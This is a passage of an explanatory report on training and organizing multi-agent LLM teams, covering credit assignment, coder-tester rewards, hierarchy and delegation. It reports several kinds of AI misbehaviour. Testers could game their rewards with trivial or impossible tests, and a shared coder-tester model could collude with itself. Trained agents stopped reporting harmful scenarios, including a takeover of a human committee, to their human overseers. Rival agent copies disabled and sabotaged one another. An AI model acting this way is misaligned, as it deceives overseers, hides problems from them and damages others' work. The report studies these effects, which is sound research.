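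That seems fairer, but it can break the alignment condition. Suppose we subtract 1 from the system's value for each report written. The second report then lowers the system's value from 4 to 3 but raises the Shapley value of the tester who writes it from 0 to 1.5. A team trained this way could learn to produce duplicate reports. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a system that combines Shapley credit with a shared team reward, which could offset this effect if the team reward is large enough.

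### Coders and testers with rewards of their own

Developers may have to run the whole task again without an agent to calculate that agent's difference reward exactly. Many instead give each role its own score. They often try this with teams of a coder and a tester, because a computer can run both the code and the tests.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called CURE to train a single model as both coder and unit tester. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called AT-GRPO to compare one model trained in both roles with a separate model trained for each. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models against each other. The table shows what each method rewards.

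| Method | The coder's reward | The tester's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | number of reference tests its code passes | number of wrong solutions its test catches, provided that every correct solution passes |
| AT-GRPO | share of reference tests its code passes, counted once for the team and once for the coder | the same team score, plus how well a reference solution does on its tests |
| Code-A1 | share of new and previously failed tests its code passes | half for valid tests, half for tests that the coder fails |

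The tester's reward is difficult to design. If the tester earns points whenever correct code passes its test, it can earn them most easily by writing a test that any code passes. CURE rejects such a reward for this reason, but the tester's own score in AT-GRPO has nearly the same form. The team score may not correct the problem, because AT-GRPO compares alternative sets of tests as soon as the tester writes them, before the coder has used them to improve the program.

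CURE uses a more elaborate rule. Suppose the coder has produced six correct solutions and ten wrong ones. If all six correct solutions pass a test, the test earns 1 point for each wrong solution it catches, so it earns 8 if it catches eight. If even one correct solution fails, the test loses 1 point for each wrong solution that passes. This penalizes tests that reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, but a test that nothing can pass earns 0, the same as a test that everything passes. Training would still discourage both when other tests for the same task earn more, but it would reinforce the impossible test if the others earned negative scores. This gap is worth closing because most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues traced in *VerifierBench* came from checking programs that rejected every solution.

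In Code-A1, the tester gains when the coder fails. That gives it a reason to look for difficult cases, but also a reason to write tests that are wrong or cannot run. The developers therefore added a score for validity. When the tester first meets a question, its reward is

α·V + (1 − α)·(1 − P),

where V is the share of its tests that are valid and P is the share of the validated tests that the coder's program passes. They set α to 0.5. A set of valid but trivial tests, all of which the program passes, then earns 0.5. A harder set with V = 0.8 and P = 0.5 earns 0.65. If α were 0.9, the trivial set would earn 0.9 and the harder one only 0.77, so the tester would learn to write trivial tests. If α were too low, it would have little reason to avoid invalid ones.

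Using a single model as both coder and tester creates another problem, which the Code-A1 paper calls self-collusion. If the model can see the code it is about to test, it can write easy tests, because the reward it gains as a coder makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. Developers can prevent this by hiding the code from the tester, but its tests then become generic and miss faults particular to that program. Code-A1 avoids both problems by training two models with opposite rewards. It also keeps a record of tests that earlier programs failed, so the coder doesn't lose old skills while it adapts to new tests.

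The opposition between coder and tester in Code-A1 is safer during training than it would be in real use. The system checks every test against a reference solution before running the coder's program, discarding unusable tests and correcting wrong expected answers. A bad test therefore lowers the tester's reward but never leads to the rejection of correct code. A software team writing a new program usually has no reference solution, so a bad test could lead the coder to change code that already worked.

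Training with these rewards can make agents better at their roles because it gives them practice, which a role prompt does not. CURE improved the coding accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by an average of 5.3 percent. A Code-A1 tester with 3 billion parameters scored 15.29 on a combined measure of test quality, slightly more than the 14.72 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model without this training.

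Whether each role needs its own model depends on how different the roles are. When Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models, giving the coder and tester separate weights raised the average score on three coding benchmarks by about 2.4 percentage points compared with sharing weights. On one mathematics benchmark, where both agents had to reason about the same problem, shared weights scored 39.6 percent and separate weights 35.2 percent.

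Training several roles also requires care in choosing which attempts to compare. If coders typically receive a reward of 0.3 and testers 0.8, comparing both with the common average of 0.55 makes nearly every coder attempt look bad and nearly every tester attempt look good. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that such a common baseline makes training unstable. AT-GRPO compares an attempt only with others by the same role at the same point in the same task. On a set of contest problems, the score of Zhao and colleagues' larger model fell from 17.6 to 10.3 percent with an ordinary method that lacked this restriction, but rose to 18.1 percent with AT-GRPO.

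### One reward for the whole team

Instead of designing a reward for each role, many developers give every agent the team's final score, which *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) describes as common practice. This leads to poor credit assignment because the score doesn't show which agent earned it. Training then reinforces everything an idle member wrote if the team succeeds, and discourages the one member who found the crucial bug if the team fails. *Maestro* (2025) adds that a global reward doesn't separate good reasoning from a correct final decision.

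*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists it could hire. All the agents used the same weights and differed only in their contexts. Every token that any of them wrote received the same credit, based on the organization's total reward. A time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. The reward also included a penalty for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, so it did not depend only on the result.

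After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set had risen from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. The full organization beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. It did worse on two of the three software benchmarks. Training compared 16 attempts at each task. Because the training signal was noisy, batches had to be very large, with 200 of these groups at first and up to 900 later. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

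A shared reward might also let an agent rely on its colleagues' effort, a problem known as free-riding. The *Orchestration Traces* survey notes that at least one shared-reward method does not directly address this problem. Zarov and colleagues found some evidence against free-riding. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 to about 60 percent. The share of organizations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, although reviews earned no reward of their own. An agent can therefore learn to look for faults because this helps the team. Zarov and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected correct work.

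### Training the orchestrator and keeping the subagents fixed

Another way to avoid the credit problem is to train only one agent. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of the language model Kimi K2.5 froze its subagents, leaving their weights unchanged, and trained only the orchestrator, because credit among the agents was ambiguous and joint training was unstable. With fixed subagents, it is easier to trace a better result to a better assignment or a better choice of agents.

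This training doesn't change fixed subagents, so it also can't give them a lasting attachment to their roles. They keep any habits they already have, and the orchestrator has to work around those. If a fixed critic rejects too much, the orchestrator might learn to give it clearer instructions, consult it less or ignore it, but the last two lose the benefit of having a critic.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* describes M-GRPO, which trains the main agent and its subagents together. It first estimates what each agent contributes by comparing the results of differently composed teams, an approach similar to a difference reward. It then compares each agent's own attempts with one another. *Tree-based Credit Assignment* proposes a similar comparison at single points in a run, where the system tries several actions by one agent and estimates how much each affects the result. Both methods require extra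 computation because every alternative team or branch must produce something the system can score.

A software team could use a form that takes less computation, rewarding the tester with the value of the final program minus its value just before the tester's first report. The tester cannot change that earlier value, so the reward is aligned. It would still be noisy, because the final program also depends on how well the coder responded.

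### Rewriting role prompts from team results

Developers can also leave all the weights alone and improve the role prompts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, did this for teams that discuss multiple-choice questions in several rounds, with an aggregator that sums up each round. The procedure alternates between two steps:

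1. A language model evaluates each role's answers on 100 practice questions. The system picks the two weakest roles, and a language model rewrites only their prompts, using a summary of their errors.
2. The system looks for rounds in which the aggregator gave a wrong answer although at least one agent had the right one. If this happens often enough in a particular round, it rewrites the aggregator's prompt for that round.

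Li and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions with three small models and two team designs. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations and fell in four. The average gain was about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for a general prompt search with no step for finding the weak roles. Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the average is stronger evidence than any single result.

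In these experiments, a role counts as weak if its own final answers are poor. That is reasonable when every agent proposes an answer, but it would be a bad way to judge a critic whose objections help others find the right answer while its own answer stays wrong. The system might then rewrite the critic's prompt even if the critic was the most useful agent on the team.

With Li and colleagues' method, the model returns to its earlier behavior once the new prompt is removed. If a rewritten prompt makes a critic too strict, a builder can find the sentence responsible and delete it, whereas a tendency in the weights is much harder to find.

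### Behavior after training

A trained tendency is most worrying if it appears where it was never useful. Zarov and colleagues tested for this by putting their model in situations unlike its training tasks, such as one where agents could take control from a human committee and another where other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. The agents almost always refused to do anything harmful, but they became less likely to tell humans about the problem. In the first scenario, every run at step 50 included a report to an inspector, but at most 7 percent did from step 100 onward. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs that included a report to the people in charge fell from 77 percent to zero. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and later recovered.

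Zarov and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause. Training the same model alone on the same tasks would help by showing whether it also stops reporting. The comparison also starts at step 50, so it doesn't show what the model did before this training.

The training did not make the agents cooperative in general either. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund, agents contributed on average about half of what they had at both step 50 and step 200, with a peak of 81 percent in between. In another game, agents could hunt either a hare or a stag. The stag had the highest payoff but required at least six of the eight agents to join. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent, and many agents explained that they could not rely on the others.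 A shared reward evidently does not guarantee that agents who learned to cooperate at work will also cooperate in a new setting.

These tests concern loyalty to a team. The closest evidence on whether training also ties an agent to its role comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained two agents to find a path through a grid. One agent wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. With a separate set of weights for each role, the pair solved 96 percent of the problems. When the researchers swapped the two sets of weights, the pair solved 6 percent, about the same as a single untrained agent (5 percent).

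The swap shows that the two agents had acquired skills that were not interchangeable, but not that either one was still pursuing its old objective. An agent might fail in its new role because it keeps doing its old job, because it never learned the new one, or because it gives its answer in a format that the other agent cannot use. The success rate doesn't distinguish these causes, so someone would have to read what the swapped agents wrote to tell them apart.

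None of these studies withdrew a trained agent's role and then checked whether it still pursued the role's objective. Code-A1's tester, which was rewarded for making the coder fail, would be a good subject. A researcher could give the release test described earlier for critics to this tester, the untrained model, and a tester rewarded for the team's result. If only Code-A1's tester kept trying to fail correct programs, its reward would be the likely cause.

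The result could well depend on whether the roles share weights. In CURE and Avalon-M1, the same weights must behave differently under different role prompts, so a new prompt may be enough to stop the old behavior. A separately trained tester was never rewarded for changing its behavior with the prompt, so its tendency to look for faults may persist under any prompt.

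## Whether role conflict leads to further delegation

If a tester agent keeps rejecting correct programs, the developer could retrain the tester or rewrite its prompt. The developer could also put a new agent over the tester and the coder to settle their disputes. That would match the last step of the loop in human organizations, where leaders respond to conflict between departments by delegating more.

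The addition of new roles is, by itself, weak evidence that role conflict leads to further delegation, because new roles can have many other causes. Suppose the booking-program team gains a second tester because there are 200 date rules to check, a log reader because the test output is too long for the coder's context, and a mediator because the coder and the critic disagree about the year 2100. Only the mediator results from conflict between roles. The orchestrator might also add a documentation writer because it learned to do so in training.

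Designers can add roles after a failure, an orchestrator can create them during a run, and a subagent can delegate part of its own task. Most of the evidence about why this happens comes from developers' own accounts. Developers often give reasons, but they write these accounts afterwards and choose which failures to mention.

### Roles that designers add after failures

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has described several versions of a system in which hundreds of agents write one large program. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents at first had equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which they locked while updating it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Even after Cursor replaced the locks, agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

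Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which complete them. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) compared the result to a software team. The failure that preceded these roles could not have been a conflict between roles, because the agents didn't have separate roles yet.

Cursor has also removed roles, a step that March and Simon's model does not include. It had built an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. In a different version, according to Cursor, the slowest worker held up the whole system and the plan was hard to change, so the company removed the separate planner and had the agent in charge of execution do the planning too.

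The best evidence that role conflict leads to further delegation comes from a later version of Cursor's system, which Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. When two workers changed the same file, each would have had to stop and take in the other's context to combine the changes. Instead, they overwrote the other's change or abandoned their own. Cursor therefore added a neutral agent to resolve these clashes and another to split up files that had grown too large.

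The conflict that led to new roles here was between workers with the same role. They clashed because they were editing the same file, not because one wanted speed and the other wanted quality. Planners also undid each other's changes, which Lin attributes to "two pictures of reality". In response, Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared documents and added a reconciler to merge conflicting documents. When planners unknowingly designed the same part twice, changing their prompts was enough to fix this.

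It is unclear how much the neutral agent helped. In one comparison, agents running on Grok 4.5 wrote their own version of the database program SQLite. The old system had more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. But the old system made changes about 70 times as fast. If the new system kept a steady pace, conflicts fell from about one per change to at most one for every two changes, a much smaller improvement than the drop in total conflicts. Cursor had also changed the prompts, the reviews and the software that stores the code in the new system.

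Other developers add reviewers because of context limits. At Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, a separate agent reviews Devin's work and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, attributes this partly to the reviewer's clean context, since models make poorer decisions as their context grows. He also writes that agents "don't have egos", so he doesn't expect a model to review another copy's code more leniently.

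Devin and its reviewer can still loop without making progress. To address this, Cognition lets Devin use its wider knowledge of the user's instructions to filter the reviewer's findings. ExecuGraph likewise made its reviewer's remarks advisory. Both systems kept the same number of agents but took away some of the reviewer's influence over the result.

Shen and colleagues' steering agent is closer to the last link in Selznick's account, where role conflict leads to further delegation. They meant it to correct agents that put a role objective above the task, but they didn't establish that any agent was attached to its role.

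### A manager that can order revisions

Adding a supervisor can also make the work worse, which in the human loop would give leaders a further reason to delegate. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the effect of adding a supervisor in teams that wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager.

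Two teams reported on each laptop. In one team, the manager could only comment, while in the other it could reject an agent's work and order a revision, at most twice per report. Both teams used the same worker prompts, tools and data, and the same assignment of models to roles. Five language models graded the reports from 1 to 5 on utility (practical advice, analysis of causes and strategic depth) and clarity (structure, coherence and conciseness).

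| Average per report | Manager can only comment | Manager can order revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity | about 4.45 | about 4.36 |
| Words in the report | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The teams whose manager could order revisions used 51.5 percent more tokens and scored lower on both measures of quality. To express the size of such a gap, researchers often use

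d = average difference between paired reports / standard deviation of those differences.

Here the effect size (d) was 0.42 for utility and 0.34 for clarity. Both differences were less than a tenth of a point on the grading scale, so the extra cost is more notable than the loss of quality.

The loss seems to come from the revisions. The writer's first drafts did not differ measurably from the other team's reports in length, vocabulary or hedging. In the 31 runs where the writer revised its draft, the revision had about two more hedging words per 1,000 than the first draft. Revisions typically kept 88 percent of the earlier text. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the writer complied by softening its claims instead of reconsidering its analysis. The writer complied even though there was no penalty for ignoring the manager.

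This is almost the opposite of a department defending its subgoal. A writer committed to a forceful report would probably have resisted.

The evidence that the revisions made the reports worse is less firm. Some of the added hedges may have been justified, because a report based on a handful of customer reviews should be cautious about its conclusions. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which kind of team had produced each one. They preferred the comment-only teams' reports in 21 of 39 choices, about what chance would produce. One usually preferred those reports and the other usually didn't.

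The two managers also differed in what they read, not only in their authority. The manager that could order revisions read all the work so far after each step, while the other read only the latest piece. This probably mattered little, given how similar the first drafts were.

### A company with three layers

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for hierarchy. In its layered system, a top layer of three executives plans the work, a middle layer drafts and reviews an answer, and a bottom layer puts the answer into its final form and checks the format. In the flat version, the executives, drafter, reviewer and other agents discuss the question as equals. The table gives the flat team's score first, then the layered team's.

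| Model | MuSiQue: questions that link several facts | MuSR: reasoning about long stories | SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 50.3, 69.0 | 62.5, 64.8 | 28.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4, 57.6 | 69.0, 59.5 | 31.1, 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6, 32.6 | 37.4, 34.0 | 28.2, 44.8 |

The layered team scored higher than the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens. A single agent used far fewer tokens than either team but scored below the layered team in every case.

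Agachan and colleagues think the type of task explains why their result differs from OrgAgent's. A supervisor can check a short answer against a passage fairly easily, but it can only offer an opinion on whether a business strategy is deep enough. In their experiment, 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed technical specification correctly, so a manager had almost no checkable errors to fix. They therefore recommend that a failed check, not a manager's judgement of quality, should trigger a revision. They have not yet tested this rule.

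Task type probably accounts for part of the difference, but the MuSR results don't fit this explanation well. MuSR questions also have definite answers, yet the flat team did better on them with two of the three models. Perhaps even a short answer is hard to check when it depends on a long story.

The two experiments also changed different things, so their results don't measure a single effect of hierarchy. Giving the manager authority over the laptop reports added rounds of work. In OrgAgent, the layers of management reduced discussion because the executives could assign a question to a single drafter and skip the reviewer.

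Some of OrgAgent's largest gains may have little to do with supervision. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. With GPT-5 mini, the layered team declined to answer 23 percent of these, compared with 3 percent for the flat team. Even if every question had been unanswerable, this difference would explain only 20 points of the 35-point gain.

Answer length may explain some of the rest, because SQuAD 2.0 is scored by F1, the word-matching measure from the steering-agent experiment. An eight-word reply that contains the correct two-word answer scores only 40 out of 100. A layer that trims answers to the expected form could therefore raise the score without improving the agents' reasoning. The flat team also had an agent for the final answer, but the discussion around it may have made it less effective.

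Naming a chief executive seems to do little. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Different prompts told the agents to form teams, specified which teams to form, or put one agent in charge of assignments (the "CEO hierarchy" prompt). The prompts made little difference, though all the games were bad, which might have hidden a modest benefit. The choice of model, however, clearly affected how the agents worked together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their proposed changes unfinished, while newer models completed most of theirs.

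### Agents that create other agents

An orchestrator can create roles without a designer. In Cursor's system, a planner splits its part of the program into smaller parts and can start further planners for them. If planners split their parts into five at each of three levels, the system has 31 planners and 125 workers. The number of agents depends on the size of the program, and it can grow without any disagreement between them.

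Lin thinks this works mainly because it keeps contexts short. A planner never fills its context with code, and a worker doesn't have to remember the whole plan. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, similarly argues that a subagent is valuable because of what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. If a subagent reads 40,000 tokens during a search and returns a 500-token summary, the orchestrator avoids 39,500 tokens. If the subagent reads a 300-token file and returns a 500-token summary, the orchestrator gains nothing.

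That comparison suggests a simple rule against creating too many subagents, and Garg recommends giving the orchestrator explicit rules for when to delegate. He calls his work exploratory because it grew out of a single incident. ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple*, which summarizes Anthropic's advice to companies, recommends starting with one strong agent and seeing where it fails. Its accepted reasons for adding more agents are an overloaded context, a need for specialization and work that can run in parallel, and do not include conflict between agents.

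Training can also make an orchestrator delegate too much or in the wrong way. Avalon-M1's penalty for hiring too few specialists could teach a model to hire them even when the task doesn't require them. At Cognition, Yan found that managers trained to delegate small tasks gave overly detailed instructions for large ones, even when they had little information about the code. They also acted as if their subagents had all the information they had.

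The choice of roles also varies with the model. On SQuAD 2.0, OrgAgent's executives could choose among six skill profiles for the drafter. GPT-5 mini chose the subject-matter specialist 87.5 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the reasoning specialist 73.5 percent of the time. The questions came from the same set, so the difference probably reflects the models' tendencies more than the needs of the task.

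*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year at a software company with 11 worker roles and compares each role's share of the tasks with the share that experts expected. Models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 used a wider range of roles and came closer to the experts' distribution. The weaker GLM-4-Flash kept sending work to a few roles, although the rules allowed it to use the others.

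In this simulation, a weak model's poor allocation of work is enough to explain an overloaded department, though in a human firm that department might look like the winner of a struggle for influence. A distribution of work closer to the experts' is not necessarily better, since Zhu and colleagues used the experts' distribution as a reference for this one company.

### Subagents that delegate in turn

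Cursor's lower-level planners are subagents that can delegate part of their assignment, but they do so because their area is large. Its workers can't create other agents, but they can flag a file that has grown too big, which blocks further changes until an outside agent has split it up. Workers' edits keep colliding in such files, so this is the nearest example of a subagent bringing in another agent because of conflict. However, Cursor's developers had built the procedure in advance, and the workers only triggered it.

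A model may also fail to request help when it should. Cognition let a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, consult a larger one on difficult problems. SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at identifying when to consult the larger model or what to ask it, which Yan regards as a training problem. He also reports that subagents don't by default send their manager information that would affect other subagents. An orchestrator that hasn't been told about a dispute is unlikely to be able to appoint a mediator for it.

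### Three agents with incompatible goals

Another Anthropic experiment created conflict deliberately. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model.

The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

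None of the outcomes Anthropic describes involved a new agent to settle the dispute. In many of the truces, the agents asked a human to intervene, which is at least a request to hand the decision to someone else. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their original instructions.

The experiment does not fully test the human link, because the three agents had no common system goal and no orchestrator responsible for their joint result. An orchestrator that received three incompatible programs might well have created a judge.

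A better test would let an orchestrator create roles freely and vary only the conflict between two subagents. In one version, a coder and a critic would have compatible objectives, while in the other, the coder would be told to keep the code as short as possible and the critic to demand a comment on every line. Both versions should require the same amount of work and text. If the orchestrator created more roles in the second version, conflict would be the likely cause. The researchers would then have to keep the system running to see whether the new roles led to more roles.

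The table sets the links of the human loop, including the branch from conflict back to internalization, beside the evidence from agent systems.

| Link in the human loop | Evidence from agent systems | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The wish for control leads to delegation | Developers delegate widely, but mostly to limit context, save money or work in parallel | Partly shown |
| Delegation makes specialists more competent | Role prompts added little when teams and single agents had equal token budgets; training coders and testers in their roles did improve them | Partly shown |
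| Delegation makes subunits' interests diverge | Werewolf players pursued different objectives, but only because researchers had assigned them | Partly shown |
| Members come to value their subgoals for themselves | No experiment showed agents the harm they were doing and also released them from their roles | Not tested |
| Diverging interests cause conflict | Agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment | Shown for assigned goals |
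| Conflict strengthens attachment to subgoals | No experiment varied conflict and then measured attachment | Not tested |
| Conflict distorts decisions and harms the overall goal | One Werewolf player with a different objective lowered the village's win rate; mistakes explain most of the false rejections by reviewers | Partly shown |
| Conflict leads designers to delegate more | Cursor added a neutral agent after workers with the same role clashed, but it also removed an integrator | Partly shown |
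| Conflict leads orchestrators or subagents to delegate more | Agents do create other agents, but no experiment varied conflict while keeping the workload the same | Not tested |
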